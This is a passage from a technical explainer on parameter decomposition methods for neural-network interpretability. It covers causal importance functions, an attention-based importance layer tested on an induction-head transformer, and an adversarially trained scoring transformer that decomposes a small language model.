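$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\bigl(f(x \mid W^1,\dots,W'^{l,(s)},\dots,W^L),\, f(x \mid W)\bigr)$$

Without these two terms, nothing would stop every importance from falling to zero. With only the layerwise term, the method could miss backup mechanisms. Suppose two layers supply the same information. Masking either one alone leaves the output intact, so both could get an importance of 0, even though masking both makes the model fail.

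Dropping the layerwise term has milder effects. It should barely change the best solution, since masking one matrix is a special case of masking them all. But randomly masking every subcomponent in the same pass gives a noisy training signal, and the layerwise term reduces that noise. Bushnaq and colleagues reported in 2026 that the two terms work better together than either does alone, because the combination covers more varied ablations.

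The last term is the penalty on importance, which the paper calls importance minimality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |g^l_c(x)|^p$$

Without it, setting every subcomponent's importance to 1 on every input would be a perfect solution, because the masks would never remove anything.

The exponent $p$ was 1 or 2 in the experiments. The choice matters when subcomponents can substitute for each other. For example, if the output is $\min(1, m_1+m_2)$, any two importances that add up to 1 keep the output at 1. With $p = 2$, the penalty is lowest when each gets 0.5, but with $p$ below 1 it is lowest when one gets 1 and the other 0. Deleting either subcomponent alone has no effect, so an ordinary deletion test would score both zero. Causal importances do reflect that something is needed, but how they are split between the two subcomponents depends partly on the penalty.

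The penalty also cannot separate two computations that have merged into one subcomponent, as Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out in 2026. If two rank-one pieces share the same $U$ or the same $V$, their sum is also rank-one. Suppose one is needed on 10% of inputs and the other on a different 10%. The merged piece has importance 1 on 20% of inputs, and the separate pieces have importance 1 on 10% each. The total penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not push training toward splitting them.

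Most of the computation goes into the layerwise term, which needs one forward pass per matrix. The largest test model has six matrices, so each training step takes eight passes: one normal, one with all the matrices masked, and six with a single matrix masked. Training on that model ran for 200,000 steps, though it had converged after about 70,000. After training, scoring a new input requires only one normal pass and running the small importance networks, with no ablations.

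### Tests on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on seven small networks. Four of them learn to reproduce their inputs after passing them through a narrow hidden layer. Their output is $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is active only 5% of the time, so the model can store more inputs than it has hidden units. The expected subcomponents are the columns of $W$, one per input, because a column matters only when its input is active. Two of the four models also have an identity matrix in the middle, which passes the hidden activations on unchanged.

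The other three networks compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for about 100 inputs with about half as many neurons, so each neuron must handle several inputs. Fixed random vectors first embed the inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The networks have one, two or three layers of neurons, each with an input matrix into the neurons and an output matrix out of them.

| Target model | Size | Subcomponents found |
|---|---|---|
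| Narrow hidden layer | 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 5, one per input |
| Narrow hidden layer | 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 40, one per input |
| The same with identity matrix | 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 5 for inputs, 2 for the identity |
| The same with identity matrix | 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 40 for inputs, 10 for the identity |
| One layer of neurons | 100 inputs, 50 neurons | One per input in the input matrix; a block of 50 in the output matrix |
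| Two layers | 100 inputs, 25 neurons per layer | One group per input across both input matrices; a block of 50 across the output matrices |
| Three layers | 102 inputs, 17 neurons per layer | One group per input across all input matrices; a block of 51 across the output matrices |

In the first four models, the subcomponents pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were 99% to 103% of the true lengths. The older method also found the right directions in the first two models, but its components were only 89% and 94% of the true lengths because its loss for low rank penalised the size of the weights. The new penalty applies only to the importances, so a subcomponent can keep its full size even if its importance falls to 0.95.

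The identity matrix tests whether the method adds unneeded structure when it has spare subcomponents. Methods that decompose activations often find more and finer features when given more capacity. In the smaller model, the identity matrix has rank 2 and needs two subcomponents, but the method had 20 available. It used two and shrank the others to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the older method failed on this model.

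Stochastic Parameter Decomposition measured importances in the model with one layer of neurons by switching on one input at a time. In the input matrix, each input activated only its own subcomponent. In the output matrix, a single input activated many of the 50 subcomponents, so they seem to form one mechanism that copies the neurons' results back.

The result for the output matrix is weaker evidence than the others, because the right answer was not known beforehand. Braun and colleagues had decomposed the same kind of matrix into about 100 components, one per input. Bushnaq and colleagues think that decomposition was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. An experiment by Braun and colleagues also suggests that some of their components served more than one input. They removed half of the components at random but kept those responsible for the active inputs. The error usually stayed low, but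 it rose when a removed component also contributed to the output for an active input. The newer decomposition has no such mixed components, and it matches each neuron's contribution more closely.

### Failures and remaining limits

The results depend on $\beta_3$, the weight of the importance penalty. In the one-layer model, setting it too low left several subcomponents active for each input. Setting it too high pushed the importances of necessary subcomponents far below 1, which raised the reconstruction error. It also split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces instead of 50.

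Much of this splitting came from a flaw in the method. A hard sigmoid is flat below 0, so a subcomponent that falls there would stop learning. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues had given the function a slight slope below 0, which allowed slightly negative masks. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks make training unstable. They held those masks at 0 but still let the gradient through, and most of the false splitting disappeared.

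Other problems remained unexplained. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, which did not happen with one or three layers. The results for two and three layers also varied with the random starting values. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, the three researchers' employer, acknowledges that the method is still sensitive to its settings and takes considerable computation.

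The method also splits larger mechanisms, such as one of rank 50 or one that spans several layers, into many subcomponents that someone then has to group. In the toy models, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes grouping them automatically by how strongly their importance scores correlate across inputs, and reports success on synthetic models with known circuits.

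The toy models are an easy test of the importance function itself. None of them processes a sequence, so there are no other positions to use. The input matrices' subcomponents matter when their own input is active, and the inner activation indicates this almost directly. In the 1,000-dimensional models, two random embedding vectors typically overlap by only about 0.03, so other inputs barely affect the inner activation. The identity and output matrices are needed on almost every input, so their importance is even easier to predict. A function of one number can therefore succeed in all seven models without information about context.

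Bushnaq and colleagues expected that importance functions would need more input in other models. They suggested giving each function the inner activations of all subcomponents, or information from the whole network, because later layers may determine whether an earlier subcomponent matters.

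## Adding an attention layer to the importance function

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted Stochastic Parameter Decomposition to transformers. A transformer applies each weight matrix at every token, so they gave each subcomponent a separate causal importance and a separate random mask at each token. The original importance function would compute the importance at a token from the activation there alone. They added an attention layer to the function so that the importance at one token can depend on all the other tokens.

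They motivate the change with the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But they argue that a local importance function would have to give both the same score, because the word is the same. They consider this especially serious for the value matrices, because the model may give two identical value vectors very different attention weights when it processes "manager".

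The argument is correct for some parts of a transformer but too strong for others.

### What a local function can distinguish

In the first layer of a model with rotary encodings, the two "bank" vectors that enter the query, key and value matrices are identical. This is because the model rotates queries and keys only after multiplying by their matrices, as *WavePrune* (2026) describes, and never rotates the values, according to *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026).

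With absolute encodings, the vectors differ, but only by position. Christensen and Smith concede in a footnote that their argument doesn't necessarily apply to the query and key matrices of such models. In a model like GPT-2, which adds the encodings to the embeddings, it doesn't strictly apply to the first value matrix either.

A third design, used in *Shortformer* (2020), falls between the other two. It adds position vectors to the inputs of the query and key matrices in every layer, but not to the inputs of the value matrix. In the first layer, the query and key matrices therefore receive different inputs for the two "bank" tokens, while the value matrix receives the same input for both. Christensen and Smith used this design for the small transformer in their main experiment.

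From the second layer on, the argument mostly fails, because attention has already mixed earlier words into each activation. The two "bank" activations can differ even without positional encodings, because the causal mask lets the two tokens attend to different sets of words. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a causal model without positional encodings can recover every token's absolute position. In the proof, one head gives all tokens the same key, so a token at position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens. If a special start token has a value of 1 and all others have 0, the head outputs $1/t$. Counting the start token, the two "bank" tokens are at positions 6 and 9, so the head outputs 1/6 and 1/9.

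The causal mask prevents activations from depending on later words, so if two texts begin with the same words, their activations over the shared beginning are identical in every layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) treats this as a defect of language models used to represent whole sentences, and works around it by feeding each text to the model twice, so that activations in the second copy can depend on the full first copy.

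Importance functions have the same limit. "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" and "Sat by the river bank, the water rose" produce the same activations at the first "bank" in every layer. A local function must therefore give each subcomponent the same score at that position in both texts, even if the model relies heavily on the first "bank" when processing "water" and doesn't use it when processing "manager".

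| Input to the importance function | Do the two "bank" vectors differ? |
|---|---|
| First layer, rotary encodings | No |
| First layer, absolute encodings added to embeddings | Yes, but only by position |
| First layer, Shortformer encodings | By position for queries and keys; not for values |
| Later layers | Yes, they can reflect all earlier words |
| Any layer, information about later words | Absent from both |

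Missing context can make scores too high as well as too low. Suppose later words make a subcomponent necessary in 10% of texts, and the local function has no information about which texts those are. An importance of 0 raises the reconstruction loss by 2 in each text where the subcomponent is necessary, or by 0.2 on average. An importance of 1 adds a penalty of, say, 0.05 in every text. If these are the only two options, training leads to a score of 1, and the subcomponent appears to matter ten times as often as it does. If it were necessary in only 1% of texts, an importance of 0 would raise the average loss by 0.02, so training would lead to a score of 0 and leave the outputs wrong in those texts. A function with access to the later words could avoid both errors.

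### How the attention layer works

Christensen and Smith give each decomposed matrix a minimal attention network with one layer and one head. It has query, key and value matrices but no feed-forward block. Its input is the sequence of activations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that enter the decomposed matrix in a normal run of the target model. For a sequence of $s$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, the computation has five steps:

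1. Add a learned vector $p_n$ for absolute position to a copy of each activation $x_n$.
2. Compute queries and keys from the original activations, and values from the copies with positions.
3. Add a learned bias for relative distance to each query-key dot product, and turn the results into attention weights with the softmax.
4. Take the weighted average of the values, and join it end to end with the copy $x_n + p_n$, which gives a vector of $2d$ numbers.
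5. Pass this vector to a separate small network $\gamma_c$ for each subcomponent, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

As a formula, with $\oplus$ for joining two vectors end to end:

$$a_{nm} = \frac{\exp\bigl((q_n \cdot k_m + r_{m-n})/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{s} \exp\bigl((q_n \cdot k_l + r_{l-n})/\sqrt{d}\bigr)}, \qquad z_n = \sum_{m=1}^{s} a_{nm} v_m, \qquad g_{c,n} = \sigma_H\bigl(\gamma_c(z_n \oplus (x_n + p_n))\bigr)$$

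Here $g_{c,n}$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $n$. The sums run over all positions of the text, and $r_{m-n}$ is the bias for the distance from position $n$ to position $m$. The attention step and the longer input are the only changes to the original method, which already used the small networks and the hard sigmoid.

Neither the formula nor the published algorithm includes a causal mask. The table of relative encodings also has $2s$ rows, enough to cover distances in both directions. The function can therefore use information from tokens after a given position, which the target model's activations at that position don't contain.

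The relative biases let the attention step give different outputs for identical activations at different positions, through a rule such as "look at the next token". Without these biases, identical activations would have identical queries and hence identical attention weights, so their outputs would be the same. The absolute encodings on the values add information about where in the text the averaged content came from. The encoding on the joined copy gives $\gamma_c$ the position of the token it is scoring, so it can learn, for example, that a subcomponent matters only at the end of a sequence.

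A small example shows how the attention step separates two identical tokens. Take a text of three tokens whose activations are the single numbers 1, 1 and 3. Let all query-key dot products be zero, let the values equal the activations, and leave out the absolute encodings. The relative bias is $\ln 8$ for the next position and 0 for every other distance, so before normalisation the next token has a weight of 8 and each other token a weight of 1. At position 1, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and at position 2 they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The outputs are

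$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 3 = 1.2, \qquad 0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 3 = 2.6$$

If the small network subtracts 1.6 and the hard sigmoid limits the result to between 0 and 1, the importance is 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. A local function receives the number 1 in both cases, so it must return the same score for both.

Both the bias and the access to later tokens are necessary here. Without the bias, the output at every position would be the plain average of the three activations, 1.67. With a causal mask, position 1 could attend only to itself and position 2 only to the first two tokens, so both outputs would be 1.

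### A test on an induction head

Christensen and Smith tested the method on a transformer that they trained to continue a repeated pattern. Each sequence has 64 tokens. Most are chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128, but a special marker token appears once at a random position and again at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first marker. In a shorter sequence such as "k, marker, f, b, q, marker", the answer is "f".

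Transformers typically solve such tasks with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In the first layer, "f" attends to the marker just before it, so the activation at "f" encodes that "f" follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to "f" and copies its identity.

The target model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks, and it represents each token with 16 numbers. Christensen and Smith divided each of its query, key and value matrices into 100 subcomponents and trained the decomposition for 100,000 steps. Only the prediction at the final token counted, both in training the target model and in the decomposition. The table gives the average number of active subcomponents at each type of token.

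| Matrix | First marker | Answer token | Final marker | Random other token | Different subcomponents used overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
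| Layer 2 value | 0.000 | 5.053 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11 |

These scores match the expected circuit closely. In the first layer, the answer token needs a query, and the marker before it needs a key and a value. In the second layer, the final marker needs a query, and the answer token needs a key and a value. Only the last value matrix uses more than one subcomponent, about five at a time and 11 in total. Christensen and Smith attribute this to the number of possible answers. A rank-one subcomponent can only write multiples of a single vector, which isn't enough to distinguish 128 tokens clearly.

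The first key matrix fits less well because its subcomponent is also active at about 18% of random tokens, or roughly 11 of the 61 other tokens in a sequence. The subcomponent makes each token's key match the position encoding of the next token, so that each token can attend to the one before it. Christensen and Smith checked this by removing the position encoding from the answer token before computing its query. The answer token's attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, although the marker's key still had its own position information.

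### Which scores required context

The first query matrix provides the clearest evidence that the attention layer does something a local function could not. The answer token can be any ordinary token at nearly any place in the sequence. The vector that enters the first query matrix contains only the token's identity and position, which don't distinguish the answer token from the other random tokens. Only the marker just before it sets it apart. A local function that kept the query subcomponent at the answer token would therefore have to keep it at nearly every ordinary token, about 60 times per sequence. With the attention layer, the average importance at random tokens is 0.001.

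The first value matrix is weaker evidence for the "bank" argument. Because of the Shortformer encodings, the two markers enter this matrix as identical vectors, yet their scores are 1 and 0. A purely local function could not give them different scores. But the second marker always occupies the last position, so the importance function could have learned these scores from its absolute encodings alone, without an attention layer.

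The task also doesn't test whether the importance function can use later tokens. Every sequence ends with a marker, so the first marker always matters, and its score doesn't depend on what comes next. The answer token's score depends only on the token before it. By the second layer, the activation at the answer token already encodes that it follows a marker, so a local function could score it correctly. A better test would put the second marker in only some of the sequences. The first marker would then matter in some sequences and not in others, even though its activation would be the same in both.

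### How closely the decomposition matches the model

The subcomponents add up to the original weights almost exactly, with a mean squared error of $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The reconstruction loss is about $10^{-4}$, whether Christensen and Smith replaced all matrices at once or one at a time. For these measurements, they set the mask on each subcomponent to exactly its causal importance.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Christensen and Smith trained on masks equal to the importances as well as on the original method's random masks, because random masks give a noisy signal and the fixed ones help training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues warned in 2026 that nearly perfect reconstruction with such masks is trivial to achieve when the training loss includes them. The importance function can adjust its scores to produce the right output even if the subcomponents don't describe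 how the target model works. An attention layer could make this easier, since a function that has the whole sequence as input could in principle find the answer itself and switch on a subcomponent that writes it. The scores in the table follow the expected two steps, which suggests this didn't happen. But Christensen and Smith didn't report the reconstruction error under random masks, which would have been a more demanding check.

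They did compare the attention weights of the decomposed and original models, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. If the original head put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 0.385 could mean that the decomposed head put only 68% there. The decomposed model's first layer therefore doesn't behave like the original everywhere, although the final output is almost the same.

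Some of this mismatch may be harmless. The first query subcomponent is active almost only at the answer token. Where masking removes a query, all its dot products are zero and the head spreads its attention evenly. The training loss doesn't penalise this because it counts only the final prediction, which the first-layer attention of other tokens hardly affects. But Christensen and Smith didn't report the divergence for the answer token separately, so the figures don't show whether the attention matches where it affects the prediction.

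They also compared their method with a simpler baseline that shrinks the model using singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. At each step, the baseline tried removing the smallest remaining piece of each matrix in turn, then made the removal that changed the model's output least. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition needed fewer pieces to match the original output. This result supports the method as a whole but not the attention layer in particular, because the baseline has no importance function and must keep the same pieces at every token.

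### The cost of the attention layer

To find out how much the attention layer slows training, Christensen and Smith measured steps per second on the induction task with four versions of the importance function. The scalar version receives only the subcomponent's inner activation, and the vector version receives the whole activation at one position. The other two versions use attention, one run in the ordinary way and one with FlexAttention, a tool that generates optimised attention code for graphics processors.

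| Importance function | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Vector | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Attention, ordinary | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention, FlexAttention | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

At 1,024 tokens, a step took 0.1 seconds with the vector version, 0.5 with ordinary attention and about 0.17 with FlexAttention. FlexAttention therefore reduced the slowdown from a factor of 5 to about 1.7. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because Christensen and Smith had to reduce the batch from 64 sequences to 4 to fit it in memory. Even so, each step in that column involved about six times as many pairs of tokens as at 1,024, and FlexAttention still ran at 6 steps per second.

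These figures come from a very small target model and might not carry over to a large one. The attention network's three matrices have $3d^2$ weights in total, where $d$ is the width of the activations that enter the decomposed matrix. In the toy model, these matrices have 768 weights and the position tables have another 3,072, while the decomposed matrix has only 256. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each feed-forward block takes 3,072 inputs per token, so an attention network of the same design would need about 28 million weights, 12 times as many as the matrix itself. A narrower attention network would need fewer weights but might represent less context.

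More importantly, Christensen and Smith compared the versions only on speed. They ran all of them on the induction task but didn't report how many subcomponents the scalar and vector versions kept active, or how well those versions reconstructed the output. There is a strong theoretical reason to expect a local function to do worse on the first query matrix, but no one has measured how much worse the whole decomposition would be.

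### Partial reconstruction losses

The paper's other new technique addresses a problem that arises with very little training data. Christensen and Smith wanted to find the parts of GPT-2 Small responsible for two facts, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Because two sentences use only a small part of the model's weights, the decomposition can use the remaining subcomponents to build a new mechanism that gives the right answers, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that produce "golf" directly. It can then lower the importance of everything in the earlier layers to 0. Christensen and Smith often saw a pattern like this, with too many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere. This shortcut would fail on a large dataset, because subcomponents that always produce "golf" would ruin the output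 on other texts.

Their remedy is to replace only a random subset $\mathcal{M}$ of the matrices with masked versions and leave the rest of the target model intact:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x \mid W'^{\,l} \text{ for } l \in \mathcal{M},\ W^l \text{ for } l \notin \mathcal{M}),\ f(x \mid W)\bigr)$$

One version of this loss uses the causal importances as masks, and the other uses random masks. A new mechanism in the last layer is now unreliable, because the subset may not include that layer. The mechanism may also clash with the original weights in the layers outside the subset.

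The original method already replaces all the matrices together in one pass and one matrix at a time in others, but those tests can miss a shortcut. Suppose two early layers each supply a fact with strength 1, the last layer supplies nothing, and the output is the sum of the contributions, capped at 1. The tests would then miss a false decomposition that removes the fact from both early layers and adds it to the last.

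| Matrices replaced | Contributions of the three layers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First early layer only | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second early layer only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Last layer only | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Both early layers | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The error appears only in the last row, and a loss must test intermediate subsets to include it. In the GPT-2 experiment, Christensen and Smith gave each partial loss a weight of 10 and the other reconstruction losses a weight of 0.1. They didn't report how the decomposition changed without the partial losses.

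Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar loss in 2026. They draw a random number from 1 to the total number of matrices, then mask only that many, chosen at random. With 24 matrices, they mask a single matrix one time in 24, and all 24 together just as often. This takes one forward pass, the same as always masking every matrix, whereas testing each matrix separately takes 24.

### The GPT-2 experiment

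For the two sentences about athletes, Christensen and Smith found 96 active subcomponents in total, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. They note that the comparison favors the method in one respect, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still works but spreads its attention evenly.

Three of the subcomponents, all in the feed-forward block of the first layer, were each active for only one athlete. Two belonged to the name tokens "obe" and "Bryant" and one to "Woods". When Christensen and Smith removed one athlete's directions from the original model's weights, the probability of the right sport for that athlete fell greatly, with little effect on the other athlete or on 100 generated facts. For Kobe Bryant, the effect was strongest when they removed the directions for both the first and the last name. The edit worked only from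 athlete to sport, and the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when the prompt asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

The intervention on the original weights is good evidence that these directions matter for the two facts, but not evidence for the attention layer. This experiment used the vector version of the importance function, which receives the activation at only one position. The two sentences hardly require more than that, because the rest of the sentence is always the same once "Kobe" or "Tiger" has appeared, so later tokens add no information that could change a score. GPT-2's absolute position encodings also let the function tell positions apart from the first layer on.

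Christensen and Smith therefore applied their attention layer only to the toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues later trained a much larger context-dependent importance function, a transformer that scores all the subcomponents of a language model together.

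## adVersarial Parameter Decomposition: a transformer that scores every part of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition because it tests the transformer's scores with ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their target is a small language model with four layers and rotary encodings, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. It has 67 million weights. The 28 million outside the embeddings form 24 matrices, six per layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block and the two matrices of the feed-forward block. They split these matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, as in Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, and trained the subcomponents and the importance function together.

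### The scoring transformer

The importance function starts from a normal run of the target model on a text of up to 512 tokens. It then has four steps:

1. At each position, take the activation that enters each of the 24 matrices and rescale it to a standard size. Five of the six matrices in a layer receive 768 numbers and the sixth receives 3,072, so the four layers supply 27,648 numbers per position.
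2. Multiply these numbers by a learned matrix that reduces them to a vector of 2,048.
3. Pass the vectors for all positions through eight transformer layers with 16 attention heads each, rotary encodings and no causal mask.
4. Multiply each resulting vector by another learned matrix, which gives 38,912 numbers, and limit them to the range from 0 to 1.

Christensen and Smith's attention layer receives the activations of only one matrix, whereas here every score can depend on every layer, including later ones. This is useful because a subcomponent can respond strongly to the activations at its own layer but still be unimportant if later parts of the model suppress its effect.

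The scoring transformer is much larger than the model it explains:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input matrix | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Attention in eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134 million |
| Feed-forward blocks in eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268 million |
| Output matrix | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

That is eight times as many weights as the target model has, and 19 times as many as the matrices under study. The one-number functions of Stochastic Parameter Decomposition have 49 weights each, so they would need only 1.9 million for the same subcomponents.

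Scoring a text takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the target model on it. Measuring importance directly would take far more, because deleting each subcomponent at each position of a 512-token text would require about 20 million runs, even without testing combinations. Most of the computation goes into training, which ran for 400,000 steps on 64 texts at a time and used 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the target model was trained on.

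### Later words can change a score

Like Christensen and Smith's attention layer, the scoring transformer has no causal mask, so the score at one position can depend on later words. This matters in "The princess lost her crown", one of Bushnaq and colleagues' examples. In the target model's last attention block, a value subcomponent at "princess" carries the information that the princess is female forward to "lost", and the model relies partly on this to predict "her". If the text ended at "princess", no later token would use this information, and the subcomponent might be unnecessary.

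The training loss compares the model's outputs at all positions, so a subcomponent counts as important at "princess" if any prediction from there on depends on it. Adding a sentence to the end of the text can therefore change the scores for the first word, although the target model's activations there stay the same.

The scoring transformer is awkward to use while a model is generating text, because each new token can change all the earlier scores. A language model can store its keys and values for earlier tokens and process only the newest one, but the scoring transformer has to process the whole text again. Updating the scores after every token of a 512-token text means processing 131,328 positions instead of 512, about 257 times as many.

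In the last layer, the query, output and feed-forward matrices at a position affect only the prediction made there, so their correct scores can't depend on later words. If their scores changed when the text continued, at least one set of scores would be inaccurate. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report testing this, though it would be a simple way to check whether the function uses later words only where they matter.

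### Why a powerful importance function needs a strict test

An importance function that takes the whole text as input could in principle compute the answer itself and switch on a subcomponent that writes it. This risk is greater for the scoring transformer because it receives the target model's activations from every layer, and the last layer's activations nearly determine the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary decomposition that works like a lookup table. It resembles Braun and colleagues' example of separate expert networks, but has one invented piece for each training text. Each piece reproduces the target model's output on its own text, and has importance 1 on that text and 0 on all others. A leftover piece makes the pieces add up to the original weights and always has importance 0. If the masks equal the importances, the output on every training text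 is perfect, although the decomposition has only memorised the answers.

Suppose the target model has a single weight of 2, and there are 100 texts. The table could have 100 pieces of 2 each and a leftover piece of −198. Keeping only the important piece gives a weight of 2, which is correct. But the other pieces are supposed to be unnecessary, so keeping any of them shouldn't change the output. Keeping one more raises the weight to 4, and keeping all 100 without the leftover raises it to 200.

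The remedy is to require the right output for every combination of masks the scores allow. This also lets researchers combine explanations of different texts. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and a second set does so on another, a model with both sets should work on both texts. The lookup table fails this test because the pieces for two texts add up to 4.

### How the adversarial masks work

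Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tests such combinations with random masks. These would reveal the problem in the table above, since the leftover piece alone would add anything from −198 to 0. But random masks can miss errors that many subcomponents cause together.

Suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents each affect an output slightly, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01. Under random masks, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.09 from zero. A mask that keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones shifts the output by 5.

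Adversarial masks search for such combinations. They combine the importance $g_c$ with a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, called the source, in the same formula as random masks, $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$. But the source is no longer random. An optimiser adjusts it to make the output worse:

1. Run the target model normally and compute the importances.
2. Build the masks from the current sources and run the masked model.
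3. Measure the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.
4. Move each source in the direction that increases the divergence, and set any value below 0 or above 1 back to the limit.
5. After two such updates, train the subcomponents and the scoring transformer to reduce the divergence under the new masks. The same run also provides a third update for the sources.
6. Keep the sources for the next batch of texts.

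The adversary can't alter a subcomponent with importance 1, so training can protect the output by raising importances. The penalty on importance pushes them down.

Adversarial masks make the scores a closer lower bound on what the model needs. In the earlier example, a subcomponent has output $\min(1, 2m)$, so the model needs half of it for full output. Random masks with a penalty of $0.01g$ gave a best importance $g$ of about 0.46. The worst mask is $m = g$, so the adversarial loss with the same penalty is $(1-2g)^2 + 0.01g$, which is lowest at $g \approx 0.499$.

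Bushnaq and colleagues also kept the random masks and weighted the two losses equally. The random masks stop training from stalling early and from focusing on the worst case at the expense of the average. In both losses, only a random subset of the 24 matrices is masked at each step.

They also made two changes to the decomposition itself. First, they treat the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra piece with an importance of 0. The adversary can keep or remove this piece, so it can't safely hold anything the model needs. Second, they added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often:

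$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}|^p$$

The sum $s_c$ runs over all $T$ positions of all $B$ texts in a batch. This penalty helps separate merged subcomponents, which the earlier penalty couldn't do. In a batch of 32,768 positions, the penalty for one merged subcomponent with importance 1 at 20% of positions is about 9% higher than the total for two separate subcomponents, each with importance 1 at 10% of positions.

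### Why the masks are shared, and why complete robustness is too strict

An adversary that could choose new masks for every text would make even good decompositions fail. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits it isn't using still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally cancels out, but an adversary could remove every unused circuit except those whose noise is positive on a given text, which would change the output greatly.

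Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find flaws that affect many texts rather than such coincidences, so in their evaluations it must use the same sources for every text in a batch. Suppose the signs in the example with 1,000 subcomponents vary at random from text to text. One mask shared by 128 texts can then shift the output by only about 0.35 on average, instead of 5. If the signs are the same in every text, the shared mask still shifts it by 5.

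The restriction also fits how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents for every input. That choice would be very unlikely to match the noise in an unrelated text, but it could easily trigger a flaw that many texts share.

Training uses an approximation that takes less compute. Each of the 64 places in the batch has its own sources at every position, about 1.3 billion numbers in total, and these keep their values from one batch of texts to the next. A source typically moves by about 0.01 per update, so it needs around 30 batches to get from 0 to 1 and can't adapt to a single text. But training might find a solution that keeps these sources stuck at values that do little harm, so the evaluations start with new sources and use more updates.

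### How much of the model the important parts reproduce

About 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use after training. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) have an importance above zero at any one position. That is about nine per matrix, although each matrix has a rank of up to 768.

Some scores hardly vary with context. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer, which together direct attention to recent tokens, are important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions, respectively. A fixed score would describe them almost as well. A feed-forward subcomponent that is active mainly on verbs is more selective. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has importance 1 at the first "like" and 0 at the second. But its inner activation also differs (19.1 and 2.9), so a local importance function could probably have distinguished the two.

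Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the important subcomponents are enough by measuring how well the masked model predicts real text. They used cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. They also found the point in the target model's training at which its loss matched the masked model's.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
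|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

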